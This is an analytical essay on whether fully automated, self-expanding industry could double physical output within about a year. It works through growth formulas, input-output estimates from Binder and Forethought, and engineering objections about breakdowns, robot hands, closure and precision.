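# Objections from engineers and economists to a robot-driven industrial explosion

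## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating growth in physical production that would begin once machines can make more machines without human labour. Robots would build and run factories, which would produce more robots and factory equipment. Physical output now doubles every few decades, but in an industrial explosion it would double within a few years, and later perhaps faster still. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, named the idea by analogy with an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI.

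The claim's main proponents are researchers at Forethought and Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates the doubling time of a fully automated economy at about a year. Engineers who doubt the claim point to breakdowns, maintenance and the slow start-up of new plants. Economists who doubt it, such as Jones and Tonetti (2026) in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that the tasks slowest to improve hold back the rest.

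Most of the argument is about speed, because the consequences depend on it. Binder notes that if economies double every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. If doubling took ten years, the same head start would mean producing about 15 per cent more.

### A self-expanding industry, not a self-copying robot

The mathematician John von Neumann studied the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it puts all its output back into making more of its own equipment. Economists call this the Von Neumann growth rate, and the industrial explosion is a problem of this kind. The phrase "self-replicating robots" suggests a machine that gathers metal and builds a copy of itself. Von Neumann studied something like this separately in the 1940s. His "universal constructor" is a pattern in a grid-based mathematical world that builds a complete copy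 of itself.

Forethought says that a single robot probably could not replicate itself. It expects "a whole array of actuators in a set of factories", where an actuator is any device that moves or shapes things, from a robot hand to an excavator. Each factory makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The array as a whole can produce everything in it, so no single member needs to be able to copy itself, just as no firm today makes a lathe starting from ore. The claim is therefore consistent with the objection that no robot could ever build a robot unaided, which may well be true.

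The distinction also counts against some of the proponents' more striking numbers. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. He estimates that industry would take roughly nine times as long to double, because the steelworks, power stations and buildings that robot production depends on have to double as well. In the fastest-growing economy that Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) describes, making robots takes up 1.4 per cent of output and construction almost a fifth.

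Fast growth in one product also does not amount to an industrial explosion. Forethought cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as goods that have doubled about every two years, but each drew on a much larger economy for materials, machinery and workers, as robots do now. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* puts the average doubling time of robot production at about three years, and finds that high-precision reducers (the gearboxes in robot joints) currently cap humanoid output at around 500,000 a year, some thirty times the present level. Robot makers can use existing capacity up to that ceiling, but going beyond it requires new reducer factories, and the growth of the whole array starts to matter.

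### What full automation grants

The calculations assume full automation, meaning that AI and robots can do every task in production that people now do. The argument depends on this assumption more than on any other. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain why in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Today machines and workers complement each other, so the scarcer of the two limits output, and a factory without staff produces nothing. The workforce cannot grow nearly as fast as the number of machines, so it becomes the limit. Once machines substitute closely enough for people, labour no longer limits output, and more machinery means proportionately more output. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) derives the same result as a limit, with output tending to a constant multiplied by the stock of capital as the automated share of tasks approaches one.

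People disagree about how much is lost if automation stops just short of complete. Binder argues that if people must still do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. That is still a limit, though a high one, and production can reach it only if the freed workers can do the remaining task.

There are therefore two disputes, which people often confuse: how fast industry could grow with full automation, and whether full automation is a justified assumption. Binder's series argues that economists who forecast a few extra percentage points of growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology, not economics. This seems right about forecasts that low, but it does not settle whether doubling takes one year or five, because a robot able to do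 every human job can still break down, and a plant built entirely by robots still has to be tested and brought up to full output.

The assumption of full automation also covers more than the word "robot" suggests. It includes the maintenance technician's ability to hear a failing bearing as well as the assembly worker's manual work. A reader who reposted the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* by Moorhouse (2026) on a discussion forum remarked that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This is a fair description of calculations that start from full automation.

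### The growth formula

The *capital stock* is the lasting equipment used in production: factories, machines, robots and infrastructure. In Binder's series, the US capital stock is about $34 trillion, including some $7 trillion of public roads, waterworks and power utilities. *Output* here means what that stock produces in a year, minus the materials used up in production, so that the steel in a lathe is not counted twice. *Reinvestment* is the part of output that becomes new capital instead of being consumed. *Depreciation* is the share of the stock lost each year to wear, decay or obsolescence. *Gross growth* includes all new capital, while *net growth* includes only what is left after replacing those losses.

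Now suppose that there is only one good, which serves both as machine and as product. Then:

**net growth = reinvested share × (yearly output ÷ capital stock) − depreciation rate**

Trammell and Korinek write this as K̇ = sAK − dK, where K is the capital stock, K̇ is its increase per year, s is the share of output reinvested, and d is the depreciation rate. A is output per unit of capital, which they describe as the number of machines a machine can build per year. Dividing both sides by K gives the growth rate of capital, sA − d.

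Suppose a capital stock worth 100 yields 60 a year and loses 10 a year to wear. If the owners reinvest everything, 10 of the 60 replaces the losses and the other 50 expands the stock by 50 per cent that year. If people instead consume four-fifths of the output, only 12 is left to reinvest. Replacement takes 10 of that, so the stock grows by 2 per cent, even though the machines are just as productive.

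Rich economies are now roughly in the second case. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most reinvestment replaces worn-out capital. They don't reinvest more because of the labour limit. If a fixed workforce held output at 60 and all of it were reinvested, the stock would grow only until it reached 600, when replacing the 10 per cent that wears out each year would take the whole 60. Extra machines would become a poor investment long before that. Proponents expect the reinvested share to rise under full automation because extra machines would no longer stand idle for lack of staff.

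Whether it would rise depends on more than technology. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) distinguish the ability of machines to reproduce from the ability of the income they generate to pay for it. In their model, automation may for a time depend on workers' savings while reducing the wages those savings come from. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* put the worry more bluntly, asking who is buying a car every other day. Another replied that whoever controls the machines might keep building for an arms race, even without consumers. The formula does not predict what share people would choose to reinvest, but it shows that the choice has a disproportionate effect on growth. In the example, halving reinvestment from 60 to 30 cuts growth from 50 per cent to 20, because the wear stays the same.

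### From growth rates to doubling times

Most estimates in this dispute use continuous rates, which treat new capital as productive the moment it exists. The doubling time is then ln 2, about 0.69, divided by the rate. A rate of 0.6 a year means doubling in about 14 months, and 3 per cent a year means about 23 years. Forethought reports that the most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years, a rate of about 0.12 a year.

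Conventions for calculating doubling time differ enough to cause confusion. Forethought's shortcut divides the value of a factory by the value of what it makes in a year, so a factory that produces half its own value annually doubles in two years. This leaves out compounding. The stock of 100 with a net gain of 50 doubles in two years by this method, in 1.7 years if each year's new machines start work the following January, and in 1.4 years if they start at once. Two published estimates may therefore differ by seven months only because they use different conventions.

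### Where each objection acts

Each objection to fast growth changes some part of the formula, and the example shows roughly how much. It starts with full reinvestment and continuous growth at a rate of 0.5 per year, which gives a doubling time of about 17 months.

Breakdowns and idle hours reduce output per machine. If they cut production by a quarter, output falls from 60 to 45, growth falls to 0.35, and doubling takes 24 months. Growth falls by more than a quarter, again because the wear continues.

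Wear acts on depreciation. Doubling it from 10 to 20 brings growth down to 0.4 and lengthens the doubling time to 21 months, which is a smaller effect than many people would expect. In the economy that consumes four-fifths of its output, the same change turns growth of 2 per cent into a decline of 8. How much wear matters thus depends on how much output there is to set against it, and an engineer's experience of maintenance budgets comes entirely from an economy of the second kind. (The two effects also interact, since machines that run harder may wear out sooner.)

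The growth calculation needs an extra term for delay, because capital that takes time to build, ship and commission comes from the output of an earlier, smaller stock. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a one-good model in which output becomes working capital only after a fixed lag T. If g is the growth rate, the stock was e^(−gT) times its current size when the new capital was ordered, so the example becomes g = 0.6 × e^(−gT) − 0.1. The rate appears on both sides because a lag reduces growth more when growth is faster. A one-year lag gives a rate of 0.33 and a doubling time of 25 months, while a two-year lag gives 0.26 and 32 months.

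Long lags also reduce the effect of every other improvement. Doubling output per machine would raise the growth rate from 0.5 to 1.1 without a lag, but only from 0.26 to 0.42 with a two-year lag. Once the lag is at least as long as the doubling time, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of productivity. Lags therefore matter most in the proponents' fastest scenarios and less when doubling takes several years. Physical tests that take calendar time count partly as lags, since a plant waiting for test results is not yet producing.

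Unautomated tasks make the ratio of output to capital fall as the capital stock grows. If production needs an input that does not multiply with the machines, each doubling of capital less than doubles output, and growth slows towards the growth rate of that input. Skills that experienced workers have never written down could have this effect if AI cannot acquire them, or could merely lower output per machine if AI acquires them badly. Economists call the version of the formula with a constant ratio the AK model, and many of them dispute that the ratio is constant. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a sceptical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, traces two well-known projections of explosive growth to this model.

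The last group of objections concerns how the terms change over time. If the ratio of output to capital is constant, growth is exponential, perhaps very fast, but at a steady rate. The acceleration in the definition comes first from the jump from today's growth rate of a few per cent, and after that only from better technology. Trammell and Korinek illustrate acceleration from better technology with robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* goes as far as discussing the case for doubling every week. Poorer ores and scarce land slow growth by raising the amount of capital needed for each unit of output.

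The one-good formula favours the proponents by letting any output serve as capital, whereas a real economy cannot turn haircuts and breakfast cereal into lathes. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that only about 13 per cent of American GDP now goes into physical capital, including housing, and that the industries making machinery and metals would have to expand before anything else could grow quickly. Binder finds that even with full automation from the first day, energy production, his preferred measure of the economy's overall size, would take roughly four years to double and about two more to double again.

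## The proponents' case for doubling in about a year

Proponents estimate the doubling time in two ways. The first compares the price of a robot with the value of its work, which gives a few months or less. The second compares all of industry's equipment with what it produces, which gives a year or two. Forethought and Binder both rely more on the second.

The researcher Carl Shulman gave an early version of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, applied to computing power rather than factories. He reasoned that doubling the labour force yields several doublings of computing power. One offsets diminishing returns and the rest speed up the process, so each doubling takes less time than the last. This works as long as the growing sector produces the inputs it needs. Shulman pointed out that any other input eventually becomes a bottleneck, and the later estimates are largely attempts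 to count those other inputs. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) extends the discussion to an economy in which AI systems do almost all the work, and the objections it covers include the speed of doubling.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

The payback method takes the doubling time to be the time a robot needs to earn the price of another robot. In Forethought's research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar imagine that humanoid robots able to do any physical task as well as a person become available tomorrow. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar triple that because a robot can work day and night, then double it because AI would direct the robot as well as the most productive people work. The robot would therefore do $240,000 of work a year and, at a price of about $100,000, pay for itself in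 five months.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) assume a robot that works five times the hours of an employee on $50,000, and so brings in $250,000 a year. They subtract $25,000 for electricity, computing, maintenance and other wear, which means a $100,000 robot pays for itself in under six months. Binder's robot earns nearly the same amount, about $260,000 a year at $30 an hour, but pays for itself in six weeks because he assumes a mass-production price of $30,000. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the present cost of humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and at $200,000 Binder's robot would take nine months to pay for itself.

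The number of robots could grow faster than the payback time suggests because outside investors would also buy them, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse call their figure a soft lower bound on growth. But the method depends on two prices that rapid growth would change. The first is the price of labour, which is thirty dollars an hour while workers are scarce, but hundreds of millions of robots would push it down. The second is the price of a robot, which includes only a kind of rent for the factory that made it, not the full cost of building the factory.

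Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimated doubling time from five months to between one and two years to account for the cost of factories and of building them quickly. If a firm spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, each year's robots have to cover a tenth of it. If the stock of robots has to double in one year, factory space has to double too, and that year's robots have to cover the whole cost, ten times as much. With a two-year doubling time they have to cover five times as much, which Davidson and Hadshar think is possible because a robot also earns far more in two years than in five months. (They say six times as much, though 24 months is only 4.8 times five.) Building factories faster also costs more. New factories take one to two years to build, but a five-month doubling would require them within weeks, which they estimate is a fiftyfold speed-up. They judge that both added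 costs stop mattering at a doubling time of about two years.

Davidson and Hadshar then halve their figure of one to two years to a year or less, on the grounds that human thinking may account for half the cost of a robot and AI would supply it almost free. This is the weakest step, because the original figure was based on the time and expense of building factories. Cheaper engineering shortens it only if it also makes factories quicker or cheaper to build. Davidson and Hadshar give the halved figure less weight than their other estimate.

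MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a slower example, with factories instead of robots. They assume that automated factories can copy themselves in two years, which fits the lead times of one to three years that they give for power stations and high-tech factories. If three-quarters of the factories work on copying, the stock grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years and doubles in about two and a half. Their overall conclusion, that output could double "every few years or even months", covers both the robot and factory calculations.

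### Manufacturing output against manufacturing equipment

Davidson and Hadshar base their preferred estimate on American manufacturing as it is. In 2022 it added $2.6 trillion of value, meaning sales minus purchased materials and services, and used $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints both figures as billions.) If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing would replace its own capital in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6).

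The note prints the formula inverted, as value added divided by capital. That gives 0.48, which is an annual growth rate, not a time. The formula for robots is also inverted, with the wage divided by the cost, but the worked figures use the correct ratio in both cases.

A more substantial problem is that value added still includes the output needed to replace worn-out equipment. If a tenth of the stock wore out each year, growth would fall from 0.48 to 0.38. But the shortcut also ignores compounding, which shortens the doubling time. With continuous growth at 0.38, the stock doubles in 1.8 years, so the original estimate of about two years still holds.

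Davidson and Hadshar make several adjustments to get from two years to one. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which they treat as a small correction. The calculation also ignores labour costs, very roughly half the total, but they expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for this. Most of the reduction comes from AI control of the machines, which they suggest could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

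This factor comes from the proponents' estimate of how much more today's workforce could produce under AI direction. The best workers are perhaps twice as productive as the average, and the best firms about three times, which together would give a factor of six. The proponents consider six too aggressive for the doubling time because new factories are hard to build quickly. Even the lower figure is doubtful when applied to machines. The comparison between workers measures output per person, while the doubling time depends on output per machine, and a better operator does not make steel cool faster. Some of the gap between firms also comes from better equipment, which the proponents acknowledge AI could not improve quickly without advanced robotics.

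In the main text, the proponents estimate an initial doubling time "on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade". But they end the appendix with "on the order of a few years", directly after listing reasons to expect the shorter end of the range. The looser wording seems to fit better, because their calculation starts at two years and reaches one mainly through a guess about AI management.

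### Von Neumann's calculation with two industries

The $5.4 trillion figure for manufacturing leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply it, which von Neumann's method includes. A small example shows how the method works and why it gives a doubling time so much longer than a robot's payback period.

Suppose an economy consists of machine shops and steelworks that use the same kind of machine. Each machine in a shop builds two new machines a year, using one batch of steel for each. Each machine in a steelworks makes one batch a year. A tenth of all machines wear out annually. If the steel came from outside the economy, the shops' stock of machines would grow at a continuous rate of 190% a year and double in just over four months.

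If the economy has to make its own steel, every machine in the shops needs two in the steelworks to supply it. Three machines then build two new ones a year, a gross growth rate of 0.67. Subtracting wear leaves 0.57, so doubling takes 15 months. The shops work as fast as before, but now the steelworks have to double too.

The starting mix also matters. If two of the three machines were in shops and only one in a steelworks, there would be enough steel for just one new machine a year. The total stock would at first grow at a rate of only 0.23, and most of the shops' capacity would be idle. It would make sense to put every new machine into steelworks until the proportions were right.

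*The AI Industrial Explosion* solves the same problem for 398 American industries. For each one Binder needs the materials it uses up per dollar of output, the equipment and buildings it holds per dollar of yearly output, and the rate at which these wear out. If nobody consumes anything, all output has a use within industry:

**x = Ax + Dx + gBx**

Here x is the list of every industry's output, Ax is the materials used up in production, Dx is the replacement of worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital that lets every industry grow at the rate g. Finding the mix of industries that can all grow at one common rate is an eigenvalue problem, and under standard conditions it has just one solution with every output positive. In the small example, the solution is one machine in the shops for every two in the steelworks, with g equal to 0.57.

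The data on materials come from the government's input-output tables for 2017. The data on capital are coarser, even though equipment is the main limit on the growth rate. They cover about 70 groups of industries, and the calculation gives each of the 398 industries its group's ratio of capital to output. It therefore assumes that a maker of machine tools needs as much equipment per dollar of output as a maker of air conditioners.

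As evidence that input-output tables can forecast, Binder cites a 1945 projection by Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed them. Leontief estimated how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But his projection covered one material over five years, in an economy that still relied on human workers, so it supports the accounting method more than it supports extrapolating to an economy many times the size.

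### What each cost does to the growth rate

The table gives annual growth rates from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with doubling times in years in brackets. Binder starts with free labour and adds one cost after another, under different assumptions about how many hours plants run. The "emergency" hours come from a Census Bureau survey of how much manufacturers could produce in a national emergency with no limits on shifts. They still leave time for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The last column assumes no stoppages at all, and Binder expects a robot economy to fall between that and the emergency case.

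| Costs included so far | Today's hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and materials only (free labour) | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.85 (0.8) | 1.38 (0.5) |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.79 (0.9) | 1.26 (0.6) |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.51 (1.4) | 0.70 (1.0) | 1.20 (0.6) |
| Delays in building and installation | 0.45 (1.5) | 0.59 (1.2) | 0.95 (0.7) |
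| Consumption | 0.23 (3.0) | 0.32 (2.2) | 0.57 (1.2) |

The estimate of about a year assumes that plants run around the clock and that the economy reinvests everything it produces. With today's operating hours and some consumption, the same model gives a doubling time of three years.

Robots and computing have a small effect at Binder's central prices. A $30,000 robot replaces about four full-time workers because it can work around the clock, and a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130 people. No robot industry of the necessary size exists to measure, so he models one as a mix of existing industries: 40 per cent machinery, 30 per cent electronics, 20 per cent motor vehicles and 10 per cent electrical equipment.

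The result is more sensitive to these prices than his later summary suggests. Binder writes in his August 2026 essay that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. However, *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that if robots cost ten times as much and AI workers need ten times as much computing, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from under 11 months to 18. That is still fast, but the slowdown is greater than that caused by the delays or by more expensive mining. The computing estimate could plausibly be off by a factor of ten, since the figure he uses for matching a human brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

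**More expensive mining and energy** appear in the table as a doubling of the capital that mines and oil and gas fields need per unit of output. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and iron about one and a half times as much, but these increases together would lower the growth rate by only 0.02.

Oil matters much more, because people have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building four times today's capital stock would largely exhaust the rest. Binder therefore also calculates growth for an economy that runs entirely on electricity, at the prices projected for 2030. The growth rate is 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. At those rates, the economy would take 17 or 18 months to double, even before delays. The essay acknowledges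 that electrification would bring doubling times closer to two years than one. Binder means the doubled mining cost to cover the switch in energy source too, but the table's growth rate of 0.70 is well above both all-electric rates. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive.

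The **delays** in the table average one month for equipment and six months for structures. For **consumption**, Binder uses a standard economic rule in which a planner weighs consumption today against greater consumption later, and this roughly halves growth. His essay gives a more optimistic doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That corresponds to a growth rate of 0.42 a year, about half of the rates at the top of the emergency column, so it appears to leave out the delays and the more expensive energy.

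### An economy of builders and machine makers

The calculation also yields the mix of industries that grows fastest, which is very different from that of a modern economy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, construction rises from 4.7 per cent of output to 19.5, machinery from 1.1 per cent to 17.1, and primary metals from 0.6 per cent to 6.7. Vehicles, electronics and fabricated metal products each make up a little over 6 per cent, robots 1.4 per cent and data centres half a per cent. Binder warns against taking the shares literally, because they use today's prices, and relative prices would change greatly in such an economy. For the same reason, his essay measures growth in physical output and does not convert it into GDP.

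Binder repeats the exercise for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables of 45 industries and assuming free labour. Germany has the lowest growth rate, 0.39 a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.8 years. The rate is 0.50 for Japan, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France. Britain and Ireland have higher rates, but he excludes them because of faulty data. The average of the rest is 0.54. He takes this to confirm that the American result is typical, and he thinks finer tables would raise most of the figures by about a tenth.

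The averages agree, but the individual figures vary. German and French factories use broadly similar machinery, so a gap of this size between them may come more from how statisticians value old equipment, or from what each country produces, than from how fast machines can make machines. Either way, the gap roughly indicates how far the headline number could move with different statistics.

Binder could not find reliable data for China, but in reply to a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion* he said he would expect somewhat faster growth there because its economy uses more labour. A workshop with many people and few machines produces a lot per machine. The calculation keeps the machines and replaces the people with robots at little cost, so the more an industry relies on workers today, the faster it appears able to grow. The result therefore depends heavily on robot labour being cheap,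 which may be why the tenfold price increase has such an effect.

### Starting from today's economy

A growth rate of 0.6 or 0.8 applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is about getting there, and begins with a simple model in which investors put a fixed share of GDP each year into a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If g is that sector's growth rate, c the capital needed per unit of yearly output and f the share of GDP invested, total output doubles after

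**t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/f)**

The doubling time depends on the logarithm of f, the share of GDP invested, so it is not very sensitive to the size of the investment. Cutting the investment from 13 per cent of GDP to 0.1 per cent lengthens the doubling time from about five years to about twelve.

The fuller model tracks 71 industries, starting from their actual sizes. A planner decides at each moment how much each industry produces and where new equipment goes, while keeping consumption at its present level. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. Machinery and primary metals double within months because their present output is tiny compared with what the expansion needs. Power generation grows most slowly because it is already large and needs a lot of capital for each extra unit of output. Binder uses utilities output as his measure of the whole economy because everything needs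 energy.

With present working hours and no construction delays, utilities double by 4.3 years, again by 6.2 years and a third time by 7.7 years. With emergency hours, the three doublings come by 2.4, 3.8 and 4.9 years, but realistic construction delays push the first back to about four years. If people save half of output and new capital takes half a year to start work, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

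The familiar summary of four years and then two assumes that the country's plants run day and night from the start. Binder reports the effect of delays only for that case. At present operating hours, utilities need more than four years even if every new power station works as soon as someone orders it.

Other changes make less difference than one might expect. Saving more than about 70 per cent of output does not speed up growth any further, because the makers of capital goods cannot expand any faster. Taking apart the $50 trillion of existing buildings and equipment for reuse would not help much either. Most of it is producing things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories. Even if nothing were lost, dismantling it would save a few months at most.

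Robots do not slow the transition in this model. Their number passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder compares this with Epoch AI's study of robot supply chains, which found production of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year plausible by 2030 if demand surged, and concludes that his initial build-up is "not manifestly insane". He says the whole transition could take longer because investors might take time to redirect their capital and the first automated building sites would be slower than later ones. It could also be faster, because industry may have shifted substantially towards automation before the last human tasks disappear.

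### What the estimates take as given

The estimates are less independent than their agreement suggests. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes its result as in line with Forethought's, but Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the comparison of output with capital. Davidson in turn commented on Binder's series, and Moorhouse commented on Forethought's note. Binder's work is far more thorough than the earlier estimates, but it does not independently confirm them.

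The proponents all assume that capable robots already exist. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder says he assumes the research and development behind AI and robotic workers is finished. His robots work all 8,760 hours in a year, a figure not based on experience with any machine. MacAskill and Moorhouse do allow $25,000 a year for upkeep and running costs, but this is also an assumption, which they justify by comparing it with the rate at which other capital loses value.

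Binder also assumes that doubling equipment and materials always doubles output, even after the machinery industry has grown to many times its present size. His readers found this hardest to accept for chipmaking. One argued in the comments that advanced semiconductors might be the main bottleneck, because the industry is very complex, has long lead times, and may not expand quickly however much money it receives. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the necessary capital and that a larger chip industry can compensate for longer lead times. He admitted, though, that he had not investigated this in detail and that the problem might be hidden in his tables because they include chipmaking in a larger industry.

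Binder considers his estimate conservative because it holds technology at its 2017 level. He argues that the production methods of that year suit human workers at human wages, and that an economy free to redesign its factories for robots should grow faster. This is reasonable, but no one has run such a redesigned factory at scale, so the size of the gain can only be estimated by calculation.

Critics can easily miss that the tables record what American industry actually produced from the equipment it had, including on days when machines were broken, batches were scrapped or new lines ran below capacity. The 0.61 in the first column already includes the ordinary failures of 2017, at the level to which human technicians and operators kept them. It does not include failures of the robots that would replace those people. An engineer who objects that machines break down therefore needs to argue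 that they would break down more often, or stay broken for longer, once robots look after them.

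## The engineers' case against self-copying industry

Besides pointing to breakdowns, engineers also object that people who have seen a machine work once assume industry could make it in any quantity. A prototype shows that a design can work, but producing the machine in quantity takes suppliers whose parts fit every time, tools that stay accurate through months of use, tests that catch bad material, and a way to repair whatever fails. An industry that copies itself needs all of this for its own equipment too, including gauges and furnaces.

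A working prototype is weak evidence that a robot can be mass-produced. Suppose a robot has 1,000 parts, and each part has a 99.9 per cent chance of being good. Only 37 per cent of the robots will have no bad part (0.999^1,000). This hardly matters to someone building a single prototype, who can replace a bearing that sticks. But a factory making a robot every minute has to reduce bad parts to a few in a million, or find them before assembly.

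Each part also depends on a chain of other equipment, and a robot that assembles robots covers only the last step of production. A robot's joint contains a gearbox, which requires gear-cutting machines and bearings. The bearings require very clean steel, and the steel requires a furnace with a heat-resistant lining. That lining must be made in another furnace, as the metallurgist Peter Marinko (2026) points out in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*.

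### Scaling up, and the shape of robots

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose companies have sold robots for homes, factories and warehouses, argues from history that getting something to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers. In 1987 he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. Almost forty years later Waymo, the leading American operator, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Brooks says that electrification, container shipping and the other technologies that reshaped the world economy each needed more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so.

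Brooks's evidence comes from an economy run by people, and he does not discuss factories that build factories. Some of the delay he describes comes from firms that wait to see how others do or don't want to change how they work. An automated sector reinvesting in itself would have less of that delay.

Brooks also records faster cases. In his January 2026 scorecard of past predictions, he calculates that Falcon 9 launches grew by 38 per cent a year for eight years, a rate he considers very high for any complex technology. At that rate, launches double in a little over two years, although the same booster can fly many times. He also mentions the V-2, of which Germany fired more than 3,000 in eight months of war. The fifty-year figure is therefore a poor guide to the shortest possible doubling time. The Falcon figure seems a better guide, but it is still only about half the speed that proponents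 expect of all heavy industry at once, and SpaceX could buy what it needed from the rest of the economy.

Brooks's narrower argument is about hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he writes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial use. The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, as it was in the 1960s. Companies now hope to teach humanoids by showing them video of people at work, but video doesn't record force or touch, which he thinks dexterity depends on. He predicts that robot hands will remain far worse than human ones beyond 2036. He discloses that his present company sells wheeled robots, which gives him a commercial interest in the question. If he is right, full automation will come later than many people expect, but he doesn't estimate how fast industry would grow after that.

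Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, agrees with Brooks about humanoids but is much more optimistic about industry. His essay *Toward deep automation* addresses AI-run manufacturing on Earth. He calls humanoids costly, clumsy and slow, and cites a robot hand that cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation and training, which is more than three times what Binder assumes for a whole robot.

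Drexler's alternative is a chain of simple machines that each make a single motion. For a product that requires 1,000 motions, a line of 1,000 such devices makes as much as 1,000 general-purpose robots working at the same speed, each making every motion in turn. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the line produces a thousand times more per dollar. These numbers are illustrative, but mass production does work roughly this way. Drexler argues that the bottleneck is designing and making the specialised devices, and that AI can relieve it by taking over the design.

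The calculation favours goods that a factory makes by the million. Drexler admits that assembling the specialised machines still takes human-like adaptability, but he gives this little weight because such jobs are rare. They are rare today, but construction and machinery dominate Binder's fastest-growing economy, and much of that work is one-off. Drexler answers in a footnote that at such volumes it would pay to mass-produce the production machines too. This is plausible for machine tools but harder to picture for a steelworks.

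The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* takes a middle position, treating humanoids as temporary labour in factories laid out for people. It compares humanoids to the first electric motors, which brought only small gains until engineers rearranged factory floors around the motors. None of this counts against an industrial explosion itself, and Binder expects redesigned factories to speed one up.

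### The last one per cent

Marinko's main argument is about *closure*, the share of its own components that a system can make. Alex Ellery's *Are self replicating machines feasible* requires a fully closed factory to make every part of itself and every tool needed to make those parts. Marinko writes that a 1980 NASA study assumed closure of about 90 to 96 per cent, with Earth sending the rest as "vitamins". He objects that the missing few per cent are the hardest things to make, such as semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors. Even ordinary wire insulation is nearly always plastic, which depends on a petrochemical industry.

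In *What the Comments Taught Me*, Marinko (2026) conceded several points to his readers. He agreed that carbon is plentiful in space and that magnetic levitation could melt nickel-iron without a crucible. He also accepted a reader's estimate that suitable furnace linings might take a decade or two to develop. Neither he nor his readers had a solution for semiconductors. One reader suggested a travelling mother-factory that carries the parts it cannot make. Marinko thought this was a good idea but that it proved his point, because the factory could build copies only until its stock of those parts ran out.

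Another reader, Randy Chung, proposed starting with crude tools and using them to make better ones, as people did with stone, bronze and steel. A factory that grew by 1 per cent a day would double in 70 days. Marinko replied that a factory able to copy 99 per cent of itself would stop growing when it ran out of the 1 per cent it had to import.

He is writing about a probe alone in another solar system, and half of his original list does not apply to industry on Earth. Nobody here has to concentrate ore without gravity or water, or keep a machine working for tens of thousands of years in transit. The closure argument still applies in a modified form. Other factories here keep making the last 1 per cent, so it does not run out, but the supply grows only as fast as their output. If each new plant needs chips in a fixed proportion, and chip output grows by 10 per cent a year, then once spare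 stocks are gone the number of plants also grows by 10 per cent a year, however quickly the other 99 per cent could multiply.

World industry already has full closure, since it imports nothing from off the planet, but a single country usually does not. The United States, for example, buys machine tools and chips abroad. A country that tried to expand alone could therefore face Marinko's problem with the goods it imports. For the world as a whole, the limit is how fast the slowest necessary industry can expand. Chipmaking is the obvious candidate, as Binder's readers pointed out.

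### Whether copies get worse

Another objection is that each generation of machines would be slightly worse than the one before. A worn lathe cuts slightly tapered shafts, a lathe built with those shafts cuts worse ones, and the errors add up. Machine-tool engineers know the underlying idea well. In Keio University's *The Mother Machine*, the engineer Yasuhiro Kakinuma explains that parts never exceed the precision of the machine that made them. (The English text calls this the "Coping Principle", presumably meaning copying.)

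A machine tool can produce parts more accurate than itself if someone measures them against an independent reference and corrects them. Without that check, the machine's own accuracy limits the parts it cuts. Today's machine tools descend from much cruder ones, which would be impossible if that limit always held.

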